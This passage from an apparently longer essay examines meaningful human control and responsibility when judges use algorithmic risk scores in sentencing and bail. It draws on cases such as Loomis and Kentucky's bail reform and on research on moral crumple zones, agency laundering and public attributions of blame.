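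A court could fail in the same way. A developer might know that the tool overestimates the risk posed by young burglars and expect judges to allow for it, while Hollis expects to answer for Webb's sentence but has never heard of the problem. An inspector could ask everyone from the developer to the judge where the tool goes wrong and whether a defendant could rightly complain to them if it did. Tracing fails if no single person can answer the first question and also say yes to the second. The *Loomis* case seems to have come close to this failure. Northpointe's staff presumably understood COMPAS, but they had designed it for corrections decisions and could regard its use in sentencing as somebody else's choice. The judge had to answer for the sentence without knowing how the company weighed the factors.

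Tracing also implies that Hollis should check the tool before she meets Webb. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare users with a pilot, who must check in advance that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. He has to rely on engineers and mechanics for much of this, so if he was careful, responsibility for a fault may trace back to them. Designers must not make the check impossible or unduly difficult. A company that keeps its formula secret from the courts makes Hollis's check very difficult.

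Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa (2022) explain in *Designing for Responsibility* that an official has to check a system before she depends on it for what she knows about a case, because after that she has no independent reasons for disagreeing with it. They apply their analysis to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk model contributed to unfounded fraud investigations of families. They think officials should check a system in proportion to the harm that a bad output could do. Checking a tool that can add years to prison terms would probably take more effort than one judge could manage alone.

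A system can meet both conditions and still be used for bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is plainly guilty because he has meaningful control over it. A legislature that wanted needlessly long sentences could get them from a tool that perfectly tracked the legislature's reasons.

### A judge with a full list

A court could pass the tracing test because one developer was well informed, even if the judge could not catch any errors. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the overseer. They see reducing risk as the main aim of oversight, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. Suppose Hollis must sentence twenty-four people in a six-hour day, or one every fifteen minutes, and the company keeps its formula secret.

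- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. Hollis has it over Webb's case, since she can choose any sentence from two to five years. A stop button that doesn't work would give her only a "pseudo-option". Adjourning the case and falling behind with her list is unattractive, but it is a real option. She has no power over a flaw in the tool, which will affect the next defendant as well.
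- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, the available actions and their effects. This is where Hollis does worst. She may know how often police rearrest men with an 8, but she can't tell how the tool reached Webb's score, and in fifteen minutes she may never get to the page with the wrong arrest.
- Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Hollis probably has it at ten in the morning and less of it by her twentieth case.
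- Fitting intentions are those that suit the role. An overseer must want to reduce the risks, while giving other people's interests their due weight. Hollis wants to pass just sentences, but she also wants to finish the list, and every check puts her further behind.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. Hollis would then bear little responsibility for missing the wrong arrest, because she lacked the knowledge to prevent it. That conclusion is too generous if she could have asked for a shorter list or declined to use a score she had no time to check. Her responsibility might then trace back to her earlier choice to do neither.

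Sterz and colleagues' account also implies that a responsible overseer can do harm. A judge who uses his power to be harsher to Black defendants may have all the control and knowledge needed to be fully responsible, but his intentions make his oversight worse than none. Judge Joe, who always imposes the program's sentence, would also count as responsible if he knew enough about the program, since he could depart from its sentence. Taylor denied that the sentences were Joe's own. Both views can be right if Sterz and colleagues' conditions establish accountability and Taylor is looking for attributability.

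All four conditions come in degrees, and a court can strengthen them through how it organises the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to a stimulating task and real autonomy, and suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Sentencing offers plenty of autonomy but very little feedback, and work psychologists count feedback as another feature of a motivating job.

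### Three kinds of human in the loop

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human-AI arrangements by how far the human's answers can change the result. It borrows from the theory of computation the idea of an oracle machine, an abstract computer that can pause, ask an outside source called an oracle a question, and continue with the answer. In the paper's model, the human is the oracle. A question is real if different answers could lead to different final outputs, not counting an order to stop.

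Let *x* be the facts of a case and *f* the human's judgment. In trivial monitoring, the human answers no real questions and can only let through or stop the machine's result, *g*(*x*). In endpoint action, the machine computes *h*(*x*), the human answers one real question about it, and that answer, *f*(*h*(*x*)), is the final output. In involved interaction, the human answers more than one real question, with no limit fixed in advance, and each answer can change what the machine does next. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate all three with a route planner and connect each with typical failures.

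| Arrangement | Route planner | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Offers one route to take or ignore | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage to stop the machine; too little power to intervene; AI errors that pass unchecked |
| Endpoint action | Offers several routes to choose from | Incomprehensible or incomplete output; bias in a single judgment that nobody checks; late notice or too little time |
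| Involved interaction | Asks about the purpose and timing of the trip, and may suggest the train | Unclear roles; fatigue and accumulating bias; an AI that adapts to the user in unexpected ways; many exchanges that change little |

The 2019 Notre-Dame fire shows how human action at the end of an automated process can fail even when the machine detects the problem. The cathedral's alarm system reported a fire but not exactly where it was. The employee who received the message was on his third day in the job. He sent a guard, who climbed to the wrong attic, and more than thirty minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

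Risk scores are normally used in endpoint action, since the tool produces an 8 and Hollis then decides the sentence. But what looks like endpoint action can be trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues read the SCHUFA case this way because the lender's staff looked only at the credit score, which a machine could have done. By the same reasoning, a judge who adds a year whenever the score is 8 is only monitoring the tool.

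That verdict seems right, but it doesn't follow from the formal definition. The judge could have answered differently, and a different answer would have changed the sentence, so the question put to him was real. The definition captures his power to do otherwise but leaves out guidance control, which depends on how he actually reaches his answers. A court can't learn this from a diagram of its procedure.

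Chiodo and colleagues think high-stakes decisions should ideally use involved interaction, because the human can catch problems before the final output. Hollis might strike out an arrest, have the tool recalculate the score, and then ask what difference a job would make. They warn that as the human and the machine influence each other more, it unavoidably becomes harder to tell which of them caused a mistake, and even a full log may not settle it. This problem seems small with a points system, since anyone can repeat the calculation with and without the arrest. It would be greater with a language model that had redrafted its reasons in response to ten rounds of comments. Even then, Hollis would clearly have to answer for the sentence, because she adopts all of it when she passes it.

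### Four remedies

Courts could try to strengthen a judge's control by changing what she sees, what she writes down and how long she has to decide. These changes are easier to defend as ways to keep her responsible than as proven ways to make her more accurate.

An explanation that listed the facts behind Webb's score, with the points for each, would help Hollis find the wrong arrest. Sterz and colleagues expect explanations to improve an overseer's knowledge, but better knowledge does not guarantee better decisions. In the Dane County bail trial, commissioners received the facts behind each score and still decided no more accurately. This is weak evidence against explanations, because the tool was poor and nobody in the trial received a score without the facts. An explanation can also show Hollis that an arrest added two points but not whether it should have, and a clear account of a bad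 formula might make her trust the formula more.

Another remedy is to have the judge record a provisional sentence before she sees the score. A high score can anchor people, making them notice the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which requiring people to think about a case for some time before making a final decision seems to counter this in part, though it makes them less willing to accept the system. Green also found some promise in asking for a preliminary decision. But a judge who has written down "three years" may defend it against a better prediction, as people in the laboratory experiments mostly kept to their own predictions.

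A provisional sentence would be worth recording even if it made no difference to accuracy. Nobody could check Judge Horne's assurance that the COMPAS scores had not changed Loomis's sentence. A sealed note of the sentence he had in mind before he saw the scores would have largely settled the matter. In Webb's case, such a note would show that the score had added a year to his sentence.

Courts could also require written reasons. If judges must give them only when they depart from the score, following it becomes the easy choice. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand because they can't think of a good explanation. Requiring reasons for following the score as well would remove that advantage. Sterz and colleagues also hypothesize that people who expect to justify themselves may pay closer attention, but this hypothesis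 concerns attention rather than accuracy. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, where most judges' overrides made decisions worse, a rule that discouraged overrides might have improved the results, although it would also have discouraged the few judges whose overrides helped. The better argument for requiring reasons whether or not a judge follows the score is that Webb would get an answer he could challenge. He would gain nothing if Hollis wrote in every case that she had considered the score and all other relevant factors.

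All of this takes time. Ten more minutes for each of Hollis's twenty-four cases would turn a six-hour day into a ten-hour one, so the court would need two-thirds more judge time. The bail studies provide some evidence that this might be worthwhile, since the commissioners who heard lawyers argue did better compared with their tool than the judges with very short hearings did compared with theirs. But the two studies differed in too many other ways to show how much the extra time helped.

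An easier way to find time is to use the machine to sort the cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides. If it has several, a human chooses among them, and for certain tasks this has produced more accurate decisions. The method would not help Hollis much with Webb. Police rearrest fifty-five of every hundred men with his score, so a set with a 90 per cent guarantee would normally have to include both "will reoffend" and "will not", and Hollis would learn only that the prediction is uncertain. The method would also take her attention away from defendants with very high scores, who may have the most liberty to lose. Narrowing the options too far is also a problem, since Faas, Uth and colleagues found in *Don't blame me* (2026) that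 people felt less responsible when an AI system left them only one.

### Is the concept too vague to use?

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, note that even supporters of meaningful human control have not settled what it should require. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve an ambiguity in the current discussion of it. The definitions are open to criticism because they call for "relevant" reasons, "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions, and a company could describe its product in these terms without changing it.

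Roff and Moyes see the openness as useful because it gives governments room to negotiate. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness of their conditions by arguing that different uses call for different levels of knowledge and power. These are good defences of a general theory, but an engineer can't build a system that meets the conditions until someone sets the level. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, take a step towards this for partly automated cars by developing more specific design requirements for tracking.

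Courts could do the same in their contracts. A contract might require the tool to recalculate a score during the hearing whenever someone corrects the record. It might also name an official who must pass a test on the tool's known errors before any judge may use the tool. Engineers and court managers could follow terms like these, and an inspector could check whether they had. The terms would not set how reliable a score must be to justify an extra year in prison, and no analysis of control can settle that.

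### Could the designers' control be enough?

Neither tracking nor tracing requires the person in control to make the final decision. A system can track the reasons of its designers or of the legislature, and a designer can satisfy tracing. In the debate on autonomous weapons, some writers insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think that careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control at a distance, but they doubt that commanders now understand these weapons well enough to do so.

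If control by designers is enough, a court might not need Hollis's judgment. Taylor's idea of meaningful public control also suggests this, since it allows officials to condemn crimes through a program they design. For some penalties, such as a fixed fine for minor shoplifting, this seems right, because a judge has little to add.

Webb's sentence is different because it may depend on reasons that nobody could have given the designers in advance. His father may be dying, or an employer may have written to offer him a job. If nobody in court could take these reasons into account, the system would not track them. The designers could add "dying parent" to a list of mitigating factors, but someone would still have to hear the evidence and decide how much it should count in his case.

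Designers' control can therefore make them responsible for the general policy, but not for the decision in a particular case. The officials who set the threshold can be responsible for treating a score of 8 as high risk, while Hollis can be responsible for treating Webb as a typical person with that score.

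## Who is blamed when an AI-informed decision goes wrong?

When a decision goes badly wrong, the public rarely divides responsibility between the officials who set a threshold and the judge who applied it. Suppose Judge Hollis gives probation to Pike, who has a low risk score of 2, and a month later Pike kills a neighbour. Hollis could get all the blame for a fault in the tool that she had no way to find. She could also escape blame she deserves by telling reporters that a validated tool had rated Pike safe, when she had barely looked at his file. A court that tries to prevent one of these outcomes can easily encourage the other, because a careless judge can use the same excuse that protects a careful one.

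### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people may blame the nearest human, even though she had only limited control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the front of a car, which engineers design to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the human similarly protects the system's reputation.

Her examples are mostly accidents. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the plane's nose when they needed to lower it. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor, so they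 had little practice taking over.

American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have upheld this even though computers now do much of the flying. Elish objects that pilots share control with the automation but still carry the responsibility. Some rules on AI in court are similar. The Chinese Supreme People's Court, for example, leaves judicial responsibility with the person who decides, whatever the software contributed. Such a rule ensures that someone is held responsible for a mistake, but that person may not have been able to prevent it.

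Operators do not become moral crumple zones after every accident. After the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, the *New York Times* blamed a computer mistake. Elish points to several differences from the crash of Flight 447. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could have known that something was wrong only from patients who felt pain. The machine had also clearly failed to do what its designers intended, whereas the automation on Flight 447 had worked as designed.

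By these tests, Hollis would be blamed less if the tool were broken than if it had worked properly. If a software update had made it ignore convictions from other states, and Pike had two for assault, investigators might find the fault within months and much of the blame would shift to the company. If the tool had worked properly, Pike would be one of the perhaps two in every hundred men with a score of 2 who commit a violent crime. Investigators would find no defect, so his release would look like Hollis's mistake, even if probation had been a reasonable choice.

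Some of the people in Elish's examples were partly at fault. The safety driver of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 may have been watching a television show. But Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's automatic braking was off. Elish claims only that such people receive more blame than their control justifies. Calling Hollis a crumple zone therefore can't settle how much blame she deserves, which depends on what she could have known and done.

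*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes calls to remove Milwaukee's district attorney after a defendant given low bail committed a lethal crime. Part of the complaint was that the bail did not match the defendant's risk assessment. As in Elish's cases, the official nearest to the decision suffered, while the tool's reputation was unharmed. But if his office had the assessment and could have acted on it, at least some of the blame was fair.

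### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe how people with power can use a system to escape responsibility. Just as a criminal launders money by mixing it with the takings of a legitimate business to hide where it came from, officials can hide their part in a decision by passing it through something else. In the paper's main example, a university department chair wants to abolish a subject but fears the anger of those who teach it. The chair appoints a committee whose members are certain to vote for abolition, then tells the teachers that the committee decided.

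According to Rubel and colleagues, someone launders their agency when five conditions hold:

1. They are morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. They ensure that something else, such as a committee or an algorithm, helps to cause the results.
3. They credit it, openly or by implication, with a quality such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how much they themselves caused.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for events for which they are responsible.

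The last condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Another chair might know just as well how a committee would vote, but appoint it out of a real commitment to democratic decisions. That chair has to account only for the choice to let a committee decide, which everyone can see.

The Houston school district, for example, used a program called EVAAS to score teachers and fired some whose scores were low. It defended the program as a reliable measure of students' progress, but measuring progress does not show how much of it is due to the teacher. In 2014 the American Statistical Association pointed out that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on test scores. The district told the teachers it fired that they were ineffective, which the scores could not establish. Teachers also could not have a single score checked, because the scores depended on one another and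 the district would have had to recalculate them all.

Rubel and colleagues think that the courts in *Loomis* avoided laundering. Judge Horne gave his own reasons for the sentence, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court requires every judge who considers a COMPAS score to do the same. They admit that Horne might have come up with his reasons after seeing the score, but say his explanation would then have hidden the tool's influence rather than his own. This may keep the case outside their definition, but Loomis would still have received a false account of why he went to prison.

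An institution can launder its agency through a person as well as through a machine. It does so if, as Green warned, it buys a poor tool and then blames the judge who was supposed to check it, making her the crumple zone. Too much blame and too little are opposite dangers for an individual judge, but an institution can cause her to be blamed too much so that it is blamed too little itself.

### What judges tell the public

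Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges who handled pretrial release in four large American criminal courts. One of them, whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall, acknowledged that when he doesn't want to lock up a defendant but the victim does, he sometimes says that a risk assessment guides the court and that his job is to set a bond in line with the statute and the score.

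Hall is responsible for the decision, the score may contribute to it, and he presents the score as a sound guide. He is laundering his agency if he had already decided to release the defendant and cites the score to the victim as an excuse because it is harder to argue with, but not if the score persuaded him and he is giving the victim his actual reason.

Many of the judges doubted the scores' accuracy but still found them useful in public. In the Midwestern court where Esthappan also watched hearings, most sessions opened with a statement that a statistically validated tool guided the day's decisions. If a score later became inconvenient, the judge would say the decision went against it and add a few standard words about the case.

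This differs slightly from selective adherence, which concerns whether judges follow a score rather than what they say about it. A judge can cite a score that had no effect on her or be swayed by one she never mentions, so a hearing transcript is poor evidence of how much a score mattered.

Some open disagreements with the tool were the opposite of laundering. Judge Garcia rejected a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score rested on a long criminal history. In another case, she detained a man with a low score and said in court that she did so because he was accused of a felony involving an extended ammunition magazine. She might have been wrong about the weapon, but the defendant's lawyer knew what to challenge.

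The judges mostly feared blame for releasing people. One judge's rule was to avoid appearing in tomorrow's newspaper for today's decision. Newspapers are unlikely to report that a low-risk man spent two months in jail when he would have come to court anyway. Esthappan found that elections and news coverage held judges to account for crimes by people they had released, but found no similar process for people they had jailed unnecessarily.

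The judges were describing their own behaviour, and court administrators helped to recruit some of them. The interviews are good evidence that judges sometimes use scores to protect themselves, but not of how often they do so.

### A cut-off in Kentucky

A change in Kentucky's bail law allows a better estimate of how much a recommendation alone can affect decisions. The state's pretrial service used a checklist that gave each defendant up to 24 points. An officer phoned a judge within a day of the defendant arriving in jail, and could mention whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). From June 2011, the law also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist did not change, and the law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could reject the advice by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

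If a recommendation only tells judges how risky someone is, this one should have changed nothing, because judges could already learn the risk level. Albright suggests that it could also make a mistake less costly to the judge, who can now say that she did what the legislature advised. In Albright's model, a judge demands money bail when

*p* × *m* > *q* × *d*.

Here *p* is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested if released without money bail, and *m* is how much criticism the judge would then face. *q* is the chance that he can't pay and stays in jail, and *d* is how bad his detention would be for her. Suppose *p* is 0.3, *m* is 10, *q* is 0.5 and *d* is 5. The left side is 3 and the right side is 2.5, so she demands money. If the recommendation lowers *m* to 8, the left side falls to 2.4 and she releases him, though she has learned nothing new about him.

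Albright tested this on about 131,000 cases. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31 per cent. The rate for high-risk defendants did not rise similarly. But the law also made discussing risk levels compulsory rather than optional, so the recommendation might not explain the whole increase.

To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright compared defendants who scored just below 14 with those who scored just above. After the reform, the lower group was 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Part of this gap came from other differences at the cut-off, such as the change of label from "moderate" to "high", and the gap had already been 6.5 percentage points before the reform. The recommendation would account for the remaining 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40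 per cent on a rate of 16 per cent. Allowing for judges who had not previously used the risk levels, Albright puts the increase at 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off.

The estimate is imprecise because it uses less than three months of data from before the reform, but a separate test is consistent with it. A judge would have learned almost nothing from the label "low risk" for defendants who were charged only with misdemeanours and had none of the checklist's risk factors. Yet their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points.

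Fear of blame would explain these results, but Albright did not measure blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or to avoid having to give a reason. An earlier study by Megan Stevenson, which Esthappan cites, found that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell equally sharply as official support faded. If the recommendation protected judges from blame only because it was in the law, the protection should have lasted as long as the law did. Perhaps it also depended on whether judges expected other officials to defend them.

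### Judges before an election

A recommendation to detain someone pressures a judge in the other direction. If she releases the defendant and he commits a crime, critics can say she ignored a warning. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail decisions around competitive partisan elections, when a judge could lose her job over such criticism. Just before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

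Electoral pressure made judges override the algorithm less often, but misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little. This may be surprising, because most judges in the same researchers' earlier study made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm. Any extra time that defendants spent in jail had little visible effect on safety, though it may have given judges some protection from attacks in an opponent's advertisements.

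Some scrutiny may still be useful. Voters punish a judge for the release they have heard about, but a reviewer who examined several hundred of her cases would also see the people she had detained for no good reason.

### Whom do people hold responsible?

Judges' fear of blame is more reasonable if the public tends to blame the human rather than the machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four online experiments with about 1,800 participants. They read about two bank workers who had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. For some participants both workers were people, while for others one was an AI system. The story did not indicate which one had erred. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave the same human worker 7 to 14 points more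 when the other worker was an AI.

This happened even when participants imagined being that worker. In the first experiment, they gave themselves an average of 48 points if they worked with an AI and 41 if they worked with a colleague. They still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI, so a shift towards the human does not always leave the human with most of the blame. In the second experiment, participants were asked how much autonomy each worker had. They thought the AI had less, which statistically accounted for a little under half of the shift. They seem to have assumed that the human could have chosen differently.

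Faas and colleagues studied how responsible people feel when an AI system has narrowed their choices. Their 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, the AI left all six available, or only four, two or one. The last emergency always ended in a crash.

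Participants with only one possible action felt less responsible than the others. They also felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the crash. But people with two options and people with six did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. The participants were members of the public, and no real drone was at risk, so judges might respond differently.

These results fit those of the bank experiment, because in both experiments people assigned more responsibility to whoever seemed to have a choice. They also suggest that a recommendation of four years would leave Hollis feeling responsible, since she could still choose any term from two to five. But that feeling would be a poor measure of her control, because a system that hid the best options and left her two bad ones might leave her feeling just as responsible. The drone experiment did not test this, because its AI removed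 only unsuitable actions.

Experiments of this kind can't establish who is responsible. Participants in the bank experiments weren't told who had caused the mistake, so their answers show only what people assume when they don't know. Rubel and colleagues cite the philosopher Marina Oshana, who argues that regarding someone as responsible does not make her responsible. Even if every newspaper reader blamed Hollis for a hidden software fault, she would still have had no way to find it. A judge who signed a sentence without reading the file would have no excuse, even if he felt that the computer had decided.

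People's beliefs about blame still affect which judges lose elections and which explanations officials can get away with. Elish warns that public perceptions can end up in accident reports and legal rules, and that people who wrongly think they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A court that knows people tend to assume the human had a choice can prepare by publishing, along with the sentence, what information the judge received from the tool and what the tool left out.

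### Who else should answer?

People hold one another responsible informally by asking for reasons, blaming and apologising. Accountability frameworks, by contrast, are rules that settle in advance who must answer to whom, for what, and with what consequences. After Pike's crime, Hollis will quickly face informal questions and blame, because the victim's family knows her name. A framework can also hold people who were never in the courtroom accountable, but only if it specifies what they must answer for. A rule that makes the judge responsible for everything formalises the crumple zone.

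A sensible framework would follow the decisions that each participant actually made:

| Who | What they decided | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Whether judges must consider a tool, and when the law recommends release | How many mistakes of each kind the policy accepts |
| Agency | Which tool to buy or build, and how to check it | Evidence that it works on local defendants, and how quickly faults are corrected |
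| Developer | Which data to use and how to weigh them | Faults that proper testing would have found, and limits it failed to disclose |
| Judge | What to do in this case | Her reasons, and anything important in the file that she missed |

Suppose a legislature recommends release for everyone below a certain score, knowing that about 15 in every 100 will miss court or be arrested again. Judges release 1,000 people under the policy, and 150 of them miss court or are arrested again. In five of those cases, the judge overlooked a threat in the file. The judges should answer for those five, and the legislature should explain to the public why keeping 850 people out of jail was worth the other 145 failures.

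Kentucky's legislators made a choice of this kind. About 90 per cent of defendants fell below their cut-off of 14 points, although judges had been releasing only 32 per cent of defendants without money bail. A cut-off of about 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. If judges felt safer from criticism under the legislators' cut-off, they were not necessarily evading responsibility, because part of it had moved to the legislature. A judge would be laundering responsibility if she used the recommendation to avoid explaining a decision she had made for another reason.

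When a judge follows a legislature's recommendation and the decision goes wrong, each can blame the other. Legislators can truthfully say that the judge was free to refuse the recommendation, and the judge can truthfully say that she followed their advice. This is easiest to prevent before anything has gone wrong, when legislators can state publicly what rate of failure they expect. They would then find it awkward to denounce a judge for one of the failures they had predicted.

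Frameworks also need to count mistakes that go unseen, such as needless detentions. A court could publish how many low-risk defendants each judge detained, alongside how many released defendants missed court or were arrested again. Publishing these figures would put pressure on judges who detain too readily to explain their decisions, which elections rarely do. The figures would not prove that any particular detention was wrong, since the judge may have known something that the score left out.

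### Private developers and public punishment

In Kentucky, the legislature set the recommendation and a public agency built the checklist. When a court buys a tool instead, a company may have decided whether to predict arrests or convictions, whether a missed court date counts as much as an assault, and where "high risk" begins. These choices affect who goes to prison, even though they look like technical settings. Voters can't remove the company's managers, and the company may keep its formula secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS.

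Taylor objected to private control on the grounds that a company's staff can't condemn a crime on the community's behalf. Even if a tool only predicted risk, accountability would still be a problem. A company answers mainly to its owners and to the agencies that buy its products. An agency that fears bad publicity may prefer a tool that rates too many people as dangerous, because a needless detention is unlikely to embarrass anyone. The company would then have a commercial reason to supply such a tool, even though nobody had voted for the harsher policy.

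Rubel and colleagues argue that when a public body uses a system to carry out a public function, it must be able to justify that use to the public as a whole, not only to the people directly affected. A court could meet part of this demand by leaving the value judgments to public officials, who would choose what the tool predicts and where the cut-offs lie, publish both, and defend them. The company would estimate probabilities and answer for the quality of its work. Its choice of data would still give it some influence over policy, because the data affect the scores, so officials would need enough expertise to question that choice.

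Rubel and colleagues point out that claiming a responsibility gap, on the grounds that nobody could have foreseen a fault, can itself be a way of laundering agency. They imagine a manufacturer that sells a robot toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler, and then says that the toy's learning process was too opaque to predict. Even if nobody could have predicted the particular accident, the manufacturer chose to sell the toy without those tests. Similarly, the company that updated Hollis's tool might say that nobody could have foreseen the fault in Pike's score, but it could have run the new version on a few thousand old cases and compared the scores. If it skipped that check, it is responsible for that choice, even if none of its engineers suspected that the update would make convictions disappear.

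## Is human responsibility worth the errors it may cost?

Even if a court settles in advance who will answer for a tool's faults, it still faces the harder question of whether judges should stay in charge if the tool makes better decisions than they do. Keeping them in charge would then lead to worse decisions, and defendants would suffer much of the harm.

Suppose Judge Hollis's court sentences 1,000 burglars a year. When the judges decide, 100 of them spend a year in prison that neither their crimes nor the danger they pose can justify. If the court always imposed the sentence that a program recommended, the number would fall to 60, with no increase in crime. No real court could know such figures, but if they were true, the court couldn't justify keeping the judges by saying that they catch the program's mistakes, because the figure of 100 already accounts for every mistake they catch.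 Overriding a program can also add errors, as in the earlier example, where a judge's random overrides added 88 in 1,000 cases. Here, forty more people a year each lose a year to prison so that a human can decide, and the court needs a justification it could give them.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the argument that humans catch mistakes to weaken as technology improves, so they defend human judgment on grounds that don't depend on results. Other writers have tried to do the same. Defenders of human judgment often say they want accountability, though much of what they want to keep is answerability.

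### Someone who grasps what is at stake

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a person facing a life-changing decision deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what it means for their life. She bases this on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are entitled to simply as human moral agents. Her concern remains even when the decision is correct and there is nothing to blame anyone for, which makes it different from a responsibility gap. Suppose Hollis and the program would both give Webb three years. In Susienka's view, Webb still loses something if an official merely reads out the program's result, because nobody has thought about what three years will do to him and decided to impose them anyway.

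She thinks the people who hand over such decisions also lose something, because judges who have to apply a law in person keep asking whether it is a good one. Hollis might begin to doubt the two-year minimum after telling a hundred young burglars they are going to prison, whereas a program would go on applying it.

The forty prisoners are the strongest objection. It would be strange to respect Webb as a moral equal by using a procedure that makes him more likely to spend a needless year in prison. If the court asked him, he might well prefer the program. Susienka doesn't want to prevent people from having AI judges if they want them, and she mentions people whose courts have a history of bias. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall. Her argument shows that a court gives something up when it defers to a program, but not that this loss is worse than forty needless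 years in prison.

Courts may also fail to give defendants this respect. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger air your flaws in public and rank you in a few minutes. He also mentions a therapy chatbot that users find easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. The first point is a fair criticism of a court that spends fifteen minutes on each case. The chatbot is a poor comparison, because a sentence judges Webb whether a person or a machine delivers it, and he can't end the conversation.

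Part of Susienka's case rests on a mistake about statistics. She writes that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, and that people deserve a judgment about themselves rather than a report about people like them. But if police rearrest fifty-five of every hundred men with Webb's score, that is a reason to think Webb is riskier than a man from a group with ten rearrests per hundred. Judges rely on generalisations too, for example when they expect a man with a job to stay out of trouble. Huq sees no obvious objection to using statistical evidence for predictions at bail or parole hearings.

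Huq is more cautious about using statistical evidence to establish what someone has already done. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue has evidence that would have been different if the screen had been another colour. The owner, who is out and assumes the screen is blue because it usually is, does not. Huq thinks evidence like the owner's can support a prediction, but that penalties based on it will not deter people, and that it may be a poor basis for blame. A sentence usually involves both prediction and blame. Records of other burglars can help to predict what Webb will do, but they can't show whether he knew that someone was asleep upstairs, which requires evidence about his own crime. Huq notes that a machine could also receive such evidence, so this is a reason to examine Webb's case closely rather than proof that only a human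 can do it.

Recognition might be compatible with much deference to the program. Hollis could read its recommendation, consider what it would mean for Webb, and endorse it. Susienka doubts that giving judges the power to override is enough, because psychological and institutional pressure would make them reluctant to use it. An endorsement seems empty if Hollis would never withhold it. But if she withheld it in only a few cases, and chose them reasonably well, her court might give up far fewer than forty years for the sake of recognition.

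### A judge who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend human judgment as part of democratic equality. In a democracy, they argue, people who make decisions should also be subject to such decisions, so that judge and judged could in principle change places. They call this role-reversibility, and their main example is the criminal jury, since a juror who convicts a neighbour this year could be a defendant next year. That possibility encourages humility in jurors and makes their judgment a form of self-rule. They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants, because a program can't go to prison.

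Their argument helps explain why accuracy might not be enough. A patient of Moor's foreign doctor may want only good results. But if a foreign government offered to run a country's criminal courts more accurately, the country's citizens could reasonably refuse, because the people imposing the punishments would never be subject to them.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that a system of AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. One such end might be to prevent punishments that lawmakers would not accept for themselves. If legislators set a program's sentences by public vote, they would be subject to those sentences too. Human judges may also be a weak safeguard against such punishments. The law would treat Hollis like anyone else if she committed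 a burglary, but a well-paid judge has little reason to imagine herself in Webb's place. Jurors may find that easier, but in most American cases a judge chooses the sentence.

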